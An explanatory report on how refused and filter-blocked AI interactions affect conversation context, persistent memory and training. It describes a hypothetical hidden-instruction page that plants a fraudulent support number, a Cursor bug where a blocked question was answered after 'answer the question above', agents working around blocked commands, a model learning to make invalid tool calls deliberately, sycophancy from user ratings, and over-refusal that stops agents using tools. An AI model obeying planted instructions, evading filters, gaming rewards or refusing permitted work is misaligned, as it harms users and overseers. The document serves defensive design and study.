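# Should refused and blocked interactions feed an AI system's memory and learning?

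## What is a blocked interaction, and where can it end up?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce answers. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and often add separate filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Many assistants now also work as agents, using tools to do things like search the web, read email or change a booking.

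Earlier assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Some now keep notes on past conversations and consult them in later ones, and some developers continue training a model after release on how people use it. Both practices draw on past interactions, some of which ended in a refusal or a block. The developer can discard the refused and blocked ones, keep them as records, or let the system learn from them.

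A blocked interaction is an exchange that the model refused or that a filter stopped, whether or not stopping it was right.

### Refusals, filter blocks and stopped tool calls

In a model refusal, the model declines in ordinary text. A filter block comes from a fixed rule or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) outside the model. The difference affects how blocked interactions can be collected. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers building on Claude, lists a separate response format for each. When a classifier intervenes, the response includes a coded stop reason that software can search for. A refusal by the model looks like any other answer, so someone has to read it or run another classifier on it to identify it as a refusal.

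Filters can stand at several points. Microsoft, in the documentation for its Foundry platform, names four:

- the user's input, before the model reads it
- a tool call, meaning the action an agent proposes and the data it would send
- a tool response, meaning what comes back, such as the text of a web page
- the output, before the user sees it

What a block leaves behind depends on when it happens. An input block leaves a request with no answer. An output block can leave part of an answer, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard. When a tool call is blocked, the model has already chosen the action, but the action isn't carried out. Sometimes a person decides whether to block an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes agents that pause before a sensitive step, such as cancelling an order, until someone approves or rejects it.

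Any of these blocks can be a mistake. A wrongful block (a false positive) stops something harmless, and a missed attack (a false negative) is a harmful interaction that got through. Anthropic warns developers that git commit hashes, the strings of characters that label versions of a program, can trigger its filters because they resemble coded messages. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its guard, which inspects each tool call before it runs, made 575 errors on a group of benchmarks, of which 307 were wrongful blocks and 268 were missed attacks. Of the wrongful blocks, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and 25.7% were cases in which the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely.

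Better classifiers would remove only some of these errors. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) attributes false positives more to unclear boundaries between safe and unsafe content than to limited accuracy. Where the boundary is unclear, people may not agree on what a classifier should learn to block.

Error rates also vary with the material. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents meet planted instructions during ordinary office, travel and banking tasks, it flagged 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. If one task in a hundred contained an attack, the AgentDojo rates would produce 54 correct blocks and 990 wrongful ones in 10,000 tasks. A learner that took every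 block as proof of an attack would then be right about only one block in nineteen.

Some blocks are better evidence about a request than others, even when they come from the same company. When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges the customer only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these included biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that a biology block is more reliable evidence than a cybersecurity block.

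### The travel agent and the false support number

Suppose a travel company runs an agent for customers whose plans have changed. A customer writes that her airline has cancelled her flight and asks what to do. The agent searches the web and opens a page of travel advice. The visible part of the page is about bad weather. Below it, in text that a browser does not display, are instructions for AI systems to remember a supposedly new number for the company's emergency support line and give it to customers in urgent cases. The number belongs to a fraudster. A filter on tool responses flags the hidden text and blocks the page before the model reads it.

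The example adapts a scenario from Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, written for the security company Forcepoint. In his version, nothing blocks the page, so the agent stores the false provider as a useful fact and recommends it a month later to a user with a cancelled flight. The scenario is hypothetical, but in October 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 showed in *When AI Remembers Too Much* that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the memory of a working travel assistant whose optional guardrails were off.

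Scammers also use false support numbers in practice. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records an incident in which Google's AI-written search summaries repeatedly displayed such numbers and victims lost money. In a December 2025 statement carried by Business Wire, researchers at Aurascape described scammers who planted false airline numbers on compromised government and university websites. These public pages looked ordinary and contained no hidden commands, so a filter that checks only for commands could miss them.

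In the example, the block leaves a trace containing the customer's request, the agent's search, the page's address and full text, the filter's verdict, and whatever the customer saw in place of an answer. The trace therefore mixes the words of a customer who did nothing wrong with the words of a fraudster and the output of the company's own software. A rule that keeps or deletes the whole interaction treats all of these alike.

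### Keeping, remembering and training

Retention means keeping a record of the trace, which does not by itself change how the agent behaves. The record can contain very little. For example, after a filter block, Anthropic's service can send the rest of a conversation straight to a fallback model. To do this, it stores the routing decision and a hash of the conversation (a short code computed from the text) for about an hour, but not the messages themselves.

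Persistent memory is stored text that an AI system can retrieve in later sessions. It works in a cycle of writing, storing and retrieving, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, set out in two formulas. Before session *t*, the system retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where Mₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, xₜ is the user's new request, and ρ is a search procedure. The system places the retrieved text cₜ alongside the request, and the model reads both. When the session ends, the system updates the memory:

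Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of the session and U is the process that turns that record into memory entries. The record includes what the tools returned, so the inputs to U include text that a stranger put on a web page.

U rarely copies everything. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a selective step that extracts what may be useful later, followed by one that merges entries, resolves conflicts between them and discards what has little value. These steps are sensible, but they create a risk for blocked material, because a summary could keep the support number and lose the fact that a filter had rejected the page it came from.

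A simple form of persistent memory is a folder of files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a system in which Claude checks the folder before it starts a task, writes down what it learns as it works, and can edit or delete the files later. The developer's software carries out each operation and controls the storage.

Training after release changes the model for everyone who uses it, because it changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) distinguishes this from memory, which influences an answer only through the text the system retrieves and leaves the weights unchanged. Emptying an agent's memory folder therefore leaves the model as it was.

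*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an unusually fast version of this process at Cursor, which makes a programming assistant. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. One round takes about five hours.

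A company can retain a trace without using it for memory or training. But how long it keeps the data can depend on whether the user allows training. Anthropic, for example, extended retention to five years for consumers who allow training on their data.

### Five destinations

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, divides a language model's memory into its weights, the context window it reads from during a conversation, and external storage. A blocked interaction can end up in all three. It can also end up in a safety filter's data and in a log that people read.

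| Destination | Who or what reads it | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | The model, in the same conversation | At the next turn | Remove the turn or start afresh |
| Persistent memory | The model, in later sessions | When a session retrieves the entry | Delete the entry and anything derived from it |
| Safety memory, or a filter's training set | The filter | At the next lookup, or after retraining | Delete the entry, or retrain the filter |
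| Main model's training set | The training process | When the retrained model goes live | Return to an earlier version or retrain |
| Log | Analysts | When somebody acts on it | Delete the record |

The conversation context is the text the model receives at each turn, including earlier turns. In the travel example, the filter stopped the page before it reached the context, but the developer still has to decide whether to replace it with nothing, a short notice of the block, or the page itself with a warning. A notice would let the agent explain the delay and look elsewhere. Blocked text left in the context can affect every later turn, and Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a turn that its classifier refused, or else to expect more refusals.

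What an agent saves in persistent memory can affect later sessions and, if the company's customers share one store, other customers. A note that this site carried planted instructions could protect the next customer, but it could also preserve the false number. That is the aim of memory poisoning, the planting of content in memory so that it misleads the system later. In a post on the security of AI memory, Microsoft describes classifiers that remove malicious content before its Microsoft 365 assistant saves anything. Errors are easier to correct in memory than in the model's weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates external memory as having the strongest support for provenance (a record of where an item came from) and for deletion. However, Yang and colleagues describe later sessions copying planted content into new entries, in which case deleting the original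 is not enough.

A safety memory is a store of past attacks and rulings that a filter consults, kept separate from the assistant's own memory. Alternatively, the company might add the page to the filter's training set as an example of an attack. The fraudster will probably reword the text and try again, and a filter that has stored or trained on the first version is more likely to catch the new one. But it might also start blocking honest pages that give an airline's phone number. Such an error affects everyone whose traffic passes through the filter, though it doesn't change the assistant's own knowledge or manner.

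If the trace enters the main model's training set, the page can influence the model in settings that have nothing to do with travel. Training on the trace might teach the model to ignore planted instructions even where no filter is present, but it might also teach the wrong lesson, which would be hard to remove. Han and colleagues describe changes to weights as harder to localise than external entries and say that removing them may require retraining. Anthropic similarly says that models do not store text like a database, which limits the company's ability to trace personal data about one individual. A developer that kept an earlier version of the model can return to it, but loses everything else the model has learned since.

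Of the five destinations, only the log is read by people. An analyst who sees the trace can check whether the filter was right, find out which other customers' sessions opened the same page, and report the number. But the log also accumulates customers' private messages, and it has no effect until somebody has time to read it. Microsoft's 365 assistant shortens that wait by recording memory updates in audit logs, where security staff can search them and set alerts.

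The travel company could reasonably give different answers to these five questions. For example, it could send the full trace to an analyst and the hidden text to the filter, but store nothing in the agent's memory.

It could also answer no to all five and delete the trace. But where a model trains on its own use, leaving examples out affects what it learns. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every example in which their model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. The researchers fixed this by putting the invalid calls back in as negative examples. The case shows that a model can learn to exploit the rule that decides which examples to discard. It does not show that discarding blocked interactions would have the same effect, because no safety filter had stopped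 these calls.

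## What happens when a blocked message stays in the conversation?

Each time the user writes, the application sends the language model the earlier messages again with the new one at the end, because the model does not store them between turns. If the application has added a blocked message to its copy of the conversation, it will send that message with every later turn until someone removes it.

A blocked message left in the conversation looks to the model like any other, because nothing in the text shows that a filter blocked it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns developers that an agent treats its message history as trusted input.

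### The Cursor bug

Cursor lets customers add hooks to its programming assistant, which are small programs that run at set points. One kind runs when the user sends a message and can block it. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Blocked messages*, a customer describes setting up a hook to block any message containing the word "basketball". The customer asked who the best basketball player in history was, and the hook blocked the question. The customer then wrote "answer the question above", which the hook let through because it didn't contain the forbidden word. But Cursor had kept the blocked question in the conversation and sent it to the model with the new message, and the model answered it.

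The hook did what the customer had programmed it to do. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the reference page for these programs, the hook receives the new message, its attachments and the location of the conversation's transcript. A more thorough hook could search the whole transcript for the word, but if the transcript contained the blocked question, the hook would block every later message too.

A second report, *beforeSubmitPrompt hook block is broken*, concerns a version of Cursor built on 4 April 2026 and a more serious use, a hook that checks for personal data. Cursor sent the blocked message to the model with whatever the user wrote next, so the user didn't have to refer back to it. A filter for personal data has failed as soon as the data is sent, whereas in the basketball case someone has to ask for the blocked content before any harm is done.

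Cursor's staff replied to both reports, saying they knew about the bug and advising users to start a new chat after a block. They have not announced a fix in either thread. As of September 2026, the reference page did not specify whether a blocked message stays in the history. A company that relies on such a hook can check by repeating the basketball test.

### When one message blocks every later turn

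Cursor's hook checked only the newest message, so it missed the blocked text left in the conversation. A filter that rereads the whole conversation is triggered by that text again at every turn. MongoDB's *Participant breaks with long messages* describes a case in which a user sent a very long message to the company's assistant for developers, and the AI service returned a filtering error. The assistant kept resending the message as part of the history, which permanently broke the chat. The report mentions only the message's length, so this may well have been a wrongful block. MongoDB has marked the bug as fixed.

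This is why Anthropic tells developers to reset the context after a filter refusal. The company's sample code clears the whole history. The refusal is easy to miss because it arrives as a successful response, not an error. An application that checks only for errors could keep sending the same message and getting refusals.

A reset lets the conversation continue, but the user still has no answer. Anthropic therefore also recommends keeping the message and retrying the request on another of its models, because the same model will usually refuse again. However, when the filter's stated category is "reasoning extraction", Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead.

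According to Strands Agents' *Guardrails*, when one of Amazon's filters blocks a user's message, the Strands Agents software automatically overwrites that message in the conversation history so that follow-up questions don't trigger the filter too. The default replacement in the code is "[User input redacted.]". Developers can have the software overwrite the model's blocked answers as well, but that option is off by default.

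### Keeping blocked text out of the history

It is simpler never to add the message. In the *Quickstart* for its guardrails software, OpenAI tells developers to add messages to the history only after the checks pass. In the sample code, the application sends the new message with the existing history but doesn't store it yet. If the checks pass, it stores the message and the model's answer together. If any check fails, it stores neither, so a harmless question can be left out of the history because the model's answer failed a check.

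The rule also works only if the checks run. If a check crashes, OpenAI's software by default continues as though the check had found nothing, and the unchecked message enters the history. Developers can turn on a stricter mode that raises an error instead.

When several checks run in a row, their order matters. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the guide to another agent toolkit, includes a sample in which one check removes API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) from a message and the next blocks any message containing "internal-only". If a message contains both a key and that phrase, the first check produces a clean copy and the second blocks the message. The software writes the clean copy into the history only if the whole chain finishes, so the original message stays there with the key in it.

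Pydantic advises putting the redacting check last, although the earlier checks then see the original text. With this order, no later block can discard a redaction. It doesn't seem to help when an earlier check blocks the message, because the chain then ends before the redacting check runs.

Blocked text can also be stored elsewhere even when the model never sees it. The customer who reported the basketball bug noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did not have the bug. Anthropic confirms that a blocked prompt never reaches the model in Claude Code, but warns that the text can remain in the session transcript and the prompt history on the user's computer. By default, the block notice shown to the user repeats the original prompt, and Claude Code saves that notice to disk.

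Microsoft's documentation leaves open whether a blocked message enters the saved conversation, so developers would have to check for themselves. The overview of guardrails in Foundry covers where a filter can act, but not whether blocked messages are saved. *Termination & Guardrails*, written for Microsoft's Agent Framework, has a sample filter that replies to the user without calling the agent. The document explains that the framework normally saves the history after the agent's full run, but not what the framework saves when the agent never ran.

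If the provider stores the conversation, the developer may also have less control over it. In an April 2026 post on chat history, Microsoft describes conversations with Foundry's prompt agents as a single thread that grows with each message and cannot branch. A developer therefore can't go back to the point before the block and continue from there.

### How an earlier refusal affects later answers

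When the model itself refuses a message, its refusal stays in the conversation along with the user's message. That refusal might make the model more cautious for the rest of the conversation.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.64% of those that began with a refusal, and attributes the drop to the refusal staying in context. The comparison can't establish that, because the attacks a model refuses at first are probably ones it would have kept refusing anyway. An earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues (2023), cited in Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), provides better evidence. They put made-up examples of refusals into the context, and attacks succeeded less often.

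Conversation history can also lead models to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models for exaggerated caution with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. At each turn, the model also received up to four of its own previous responses. Refusals became more common as the conversations went on, which the paper attributes to a build-up of responses that differed from the expected ones. That build-up could include refusals, but the test didn't isolate their effect.

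Jordan tried to isolate the effect of an earlier refusal in August 2026, using nine commercial models. The experiment was based on a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for less. The small request asked for an opinion, such as which of a class of real institutions deserved a particular criticism. The large one asked the model to rank every institution in the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan compared how often models granted the small request when it came first, when it followed a harmless factual question, and when it followed their refusal of the large request. Each model received 60 small requests, ten times each in every condition, and an answer counted as granting the request only if two other models both judged that it complied.

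| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After refusing the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models became much more willing after a refusal. The other three models in the table became less willing. But those three were at least as reluctant after a harmless question, so their own refusal can't be the whole explanation. Deleting the refusal might achieve little if other turns remain.

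The results may not carry over to other kinds of request. When Jordan repeated the test with requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, no model became significantly more willing to comply, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. Jordan also counted filter blocks separately, so the experiment measures the effect of a model's own refusal, not of a filter's notice.

### Deleting, replacing or keeping the message

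A developer who finds a blocked message in the history can delete it, put a neutral notice in its place, or leave it there.

| Treatment | What the model can still leak | What it can still learn from the turn | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the turn | Nothing | Nothing, not even that there was a block | The message, and a sensible reply if they refer back to it |
| Replace it with a neutral notice | Only that something is missing | That a block happened, but not why | The message |
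| Keep it whole | All of it | What the user asked and how they worded it | Possibly the whole chat, if a filter rereads the history |

The basketball case shows how deletion can go wrong for the user. The blocked question may stay on the screen after the application deletes it from the context. If the user then writes "answer the question above", the model may answer the last question still in its context, which could be from ten minutes earlier. With a notice such as "[User input redacted.]", the model can reply that it doesn't have the question. The notice reveals almost nothing, so it seems a better default than deletion. However, none of these experiments tested it, and it might still make some models more cautious, because Jordan's models reacted strongly to even a harmless earlier turn.

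Keeping the message makes more sense after a model refusal than after a filter block. The model has already read the request and declined it, and the user may want to ask for something narrower without retyping everything. Jordan found that when 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, were narrowed to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused.

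Keeping a message in the conversation after a filter blocks it usually defeats the filter's purpose. If the filter was there to keep a customer's personal data away from the model, any later turn that includes the message gives the model that data.

### Telling the agent why

The customer who reported the basketball bug objected to starting a new chat because the agent would lose all its context. In *Blocked messages*, the customer also argues that an agent that understood why a message was blocked could try a legitimate request instead. The agent can't do this if the message is deleted or replaced with a neutral notice.

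Replacing a blocked message with a notice that gives the reason might guide the agent without exposing it to the message. In an example from GitHub's documentation for building on its Copilot assistant, when a prompt appears to contain a password or key, the code replaces the whole prompt with a warning not to include credentials and a suggestion to use environment variables, which store such values outside the code. The agent receives this guidance but never the password. Eternal's *[hooks] userpromptsubmit* describes a similar option in code from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where a hook can keep a blocked prompt out of the history and still add other text for the model to read.

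When Cursor's own hook blocks a prompt, it can send a message to the user but not to the agent. When it blocks a tool call, it can send a message to each. OpenAI, Pydantic and Anthropic also let an agent learn that a filter stopped its tool call, so that it can explain the problem or try something else. Treating tool calls differently from prompts makes some sense. The agent wrote the tool call, so a notice about it reveals little, and the agent needs to know that the call failed before it can choose another step.

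How much a reason helps depends on what the filter blocked. In the password example, it fully answers the customer's objection. If a company has banned all questions about basketball, the agent can explain the ban but has no legitimate version of the question to try. If a user pastes in 300 lines of error messages that include one password, a reason helps little because the agent needs the other 299 lines, so removing only the password would serve the user better. Pydantic makes a similar argument about answers that quote a key. The agent has already done the work, and a block would discard it while leaving the key in the history.

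The notice in Microsoft's sample repeats the word that triggered the filter. That is harmless when the word is "password", but a filter for customers' names that did the same would put the name back into the conversation. A notice can avoid this by giving only the category, such as "a customer's name".

An agent that knows why it was blocked might also look for a way around the block. One of Anthropic's sample hooks blocks `rm`, a command that deletes files, and returns a message to the agent. An agent that learns only that `rm` is off limits could delete the file with a different command. Stating the purpose, for example that nobody should delete files in this folder without asking, would discourage more workarounds. The filter still has to check whatever the agent tries next. A user can also exploit a detailed reason by asking the model to repeat it and then rewording the request to avoid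 the rule. If an agent should never use a tool, Pydantic lets developers hide it from the model entirely.

In the travel example, the agent could receive a notice that a filter blocked the page because it appeared to contain hidden instructions for AI systems. The word "appeared" matters because the filter may be wrong, and the agent shouldn't tell a customer that a legitimate website is fraudulent. The notice doesn't contain the false support number, so the agent can't repeat it to the customer or save it to memory when the session ends.

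## What does an assistant learn from its own refusals?

When an assistant refuses a request, the record of the exchange contains the request, the refusal and often the user's reaction. The assistant itself can learn from that record through its persistent memory or through changes to the main model's weights. What it learns depends on whether the refusal is treated as a success to repeat or a failure to avoid. Nobody can judge millions of conversations by hand, so a rule, another model or the users usually decide.

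### Learning from users' follow-up messages

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. RLHI takes its scores from ordinary conversations, because people often reveal what was wrong with an answer in their next message. In a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of user messages retried a request with feedback, such as a complaint that an essay was too short, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

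One version of the method has four steps:

1. A classifier finds a message in which the user tries the same request again and gives feedback.
2. The model rewrites its earlier answer in the light of that message.
3. The software pairs the rewrite with the original answer and marks the rewrite as better.
4. Training makes the model favour the rewrite as an answer to the earlier request.

The last step increases this quantity:

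log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p) − log π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p) ] )

y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original answer, x is the conversation before that answer, and p is a persona, a short summary of how this user likes the assistant to respond. π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The quantity rises as π gives the rewrite a higher probability, and the original answer a lower one, than π₀ does.

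A second version handles requests that have no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 candidate answers, a separate reward model scores them given the persona, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

Neither version has a stated filter for refused or unsafe conversations. The filters remove, for example, non-English conversations and users with fewer than three conversations. The paper mentions that real conversations include jailbreak attempts and that these need careful handling. Its explicit safeguard is a line in the rewriting prompt telling the model to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise".

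That safeguard could fail. Suppose a user asks for something harmful, the model refuses, and the user replies that it's for a novel. The classifier could count the reply as a new attempt with feedback, so the refusal becomes the answer to improve. If the rewriting model complies because of the excuse, training then teaches the model to help with the original request, which didn't include the excuse.

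Another filter probably prevents most such cases by accident. It keeps a pair only if the worse answer is at least 1,878 long (the paper gives no unit), on the theory that unclear prompts tend to produce short answers. A one-sentence refusal is too short in any unit. But the filter would also discard cases where the model refused a harmless request and the user cleared up the misunderstanding, which are the refusals a developer would most want to correct.

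Jin and colleagues tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, all of which improved. They did not report testing whether the trained model still refused harmful requests.

### Learning lessons from past attempts

RLHI needs a user who reacts. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, describe a method that can do without one. Their model learns from whatever text comes back when it acts, such as an error message:

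1. The released model attempts tasks and records what it did and what came back.
2. The model reads these records one at a time and writes general lessons, adding each to a growing list.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the lessons in its prompt. The model in training answers without them, and training moves its answers towards what the teacher would have written.
4. The developer releases the trained model, which collects new records.

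The third step minimises the average, over every token of the answer, of

D( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the situation, e is the list of lessons, y₍<t₎ is the answer so far, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token are. When D is small, the model behaves as if it had the lessons in its prompt. The lessons have moved from text, which a developer can read and delete, into the weights.

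Dong and colleagues tried this on two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In one, the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 7.3% to 31.1%. Neither game contains anything to refuse, and the method has no step for handling refused or unsafe conversations.

In a real assistant, the lesson-writing step would have to handle refusals. These experiments prompt the model for the principles behind "winning and losing", and for lessons that apply beyond the current map. The model might count a refusal as a loss, because the assistant didn't complete the task, and write a lesson to stop declining. If it counts the refusal as a win, the instruction to generalise could lead it to turn one refused question about poisoning someone with medication into a lesson to decline questions about medication. The method requires no human labels or reward model, so nothing in it would catch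 either mistake.

Cursor uses users' reactions to train both its programming assistant and Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that each round takes about two hours or less. Cursor Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it did show. So feedback from users can teach a model to hold back. But programmers want fewer bad suggestions, whereas someone who asks for harmful help usually doesn't want a refusal.

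### When refusals count as good examples

A developer could avoid relying on users' reactions by treating every refusal as correct and training the model to repeat it. But the model might then refuse harmless requests too, because most of the words in a harmful request are harmless.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how far this spreads. They started with harmful requests, such as one for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. GPT-4o rewrote each as a harmless lookalike, in this case a request for steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. The researchers then trained models on the harmful requests paired with refusals, mixing in ordinary harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The training objective was

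L = α × (error on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answering harmless ones)

so α sets how much the refusals count.

Before training, an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of the lookalikes. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. When the harmless examples had most of the weight (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. The model refused 45% even when GPT-4o reworded the lookalikes so heavily that they lost much of their original detail.

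The harmless examples failed to help because they were the wrong kind. In a further test, the model refused 96% of school mathematics questions after training with about 22,000 general instructions. When the researchers replaced these with 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests, it refused 1%. Attacks on one benchmark then succeeded 8.0% of the time rather than 1.4%, but both rates are far below the 86% before training.

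These conditions were extreme. The models were small, the training had to teach them to refuse almost from scratch, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. A developer who added some refusals to the training of a large assistant would probably see a weaker effect. But a log of refusals has the same gap as the first training set, because it contains harmful requests that were refused but not similar-looking harmless requests that were answered. It also contains wrongful refusals, which would directly teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

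In an agent, the same kind of training can suppress useful actions. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) trained the model Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples, including refusals of harmful tasks and correct handling of harmless ones. The share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 44% to 91% in their main test, but its score on a demanding test of tool use fell from 64% to 17% because it had largely stopped calling tools.

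Refusals can have a milder version of this effect without any training. Sun and colleagues gave agents ordinary work after adding up to 20 made-up refusals of harmful tasks to the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused none of the work without these refusals, 9.2% of it after five and 14.8% after twenty. Qwen3-30B never went above 1%. But on a separate set of harmful tasks, the same twenty refusals cut Qwen3-30B's share of safe responses from 63% to 22%. The researchers suspect that the pattern confused the model. Showing a model examples of refusals does not reliably make it refuse the right things.

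### When refusals count as failures

Now suppose the travel company trains its agent on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users dislike being refused. Some users ask for another passenger's hotel and phone number, and the agent correctly refuses 90% of the time.

A thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Of the users whom the agent refuses, 80% give a thumbs-down and 20% a thumbs-up, so a refusal earns −0.6 on average. Of those who get the details, 90% give a thumbs-up, so disclosure earns +0.8. (All of these figures are invented.)

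Let p be the probability that the agent refuses, and write it as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training can adjust. The average reward is

J = −0.6p + 0.8(1 − p)

Reinforcement learning moves θ in whichever direction raises J. The slope is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(−0.6 − 0.8) = 0.09 × (−1.4) = −0.126

The slope is negative, so the update lowers θ and the agent refuses less. With a step size of 1, one update lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 88.8%. If the ratings stay the same, the rate is about 80% after five updates and 50% after ten. The rate falls faster as it drops because p(1 − p) grows as p approaches one half.

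The direction in this calculation depends only on which response users rate higher, regardless of whether the refusals were correct. An attacker could therefore deliberately rate refusals badly. If the agent had instead been refusing to give customers their own booking details, the same ratings would have pushed it in the right direction. A company that ignored every bad rating of a refusal would lose that correction.

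A second signal can stop the agent from unlearning its refusals. Suppose an automatic privacy check gives +1 for refusing and −1 for disclosing, and the company multiplies this score by a weight w. The bracket in the slope changes from −1.4 to −1.4 + 2w, so the agent keeps refusing as long as w is above 0.7. With w = 1, the bracket is +0.6. If the company later doubles the weight on users' ratings, the bracket becomes −2.8 + 2 = −0.8, and the agent starts to unlearn its refusals even though the privacy check hasn't changed.

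OpenAI has described a shift of this kind in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

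The checks before release didn't stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but users preferred it in A/B tests, which compare people's reactions to two versions. These tests are poorly suited to catching this problem because they measure the same short-term approval that the training had rewarded.

The case shows that a company can add a user rating that seems sensible and fail to notice before release that it has weakened another signal restraining the model's behaviour. The case is about flattery, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o refused less. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

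### How memories of ordinary work weaken refusals

An agent can also start refusing less when nobody rates it and its weights never change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a programming agent work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies it found useful. They then asked it for malicious code, with and without those notes in its prompt. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced working malicious code.

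The researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, but most of the damage remained.

That result came from one agent built on one model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect across seven models. The agents collected lessons from harmless tasks on realistic websites and then faced 100 harmful browser tasks. To check whether the extra text alone caused the effect, the researchers also ran five of the models with the lessons replaced by extra instructions of about the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that these five agents carried out.

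| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the lessons seems responsible. In a simulated household, for example, one lesson advised the agent to find and activate key components, such as lighting, at the start of a task. When a user asked it to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson and planned to comply. The lesson was harmless where the agent learned it, but it was about how to get things done, and a memory full of such lessons contains little about when to stop.

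Sun and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. They gave agents between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request, all in one conversation, and all seven models became safer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, responded safely to 24% of harmful requests at the start of a conversation and 62% after 20 tasks.

The difference may lie in what each memory kept. Sun and colleagues left whole tasks in the conversation and found that the users' ordinary requests mattered more for safety than the agent's responses. A distilled lesson keeps the method but drops the request it was for. If this is right, an agent that stored whole examples might keep refusing more reliably than one that stored distilled lessons. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of memory directly.

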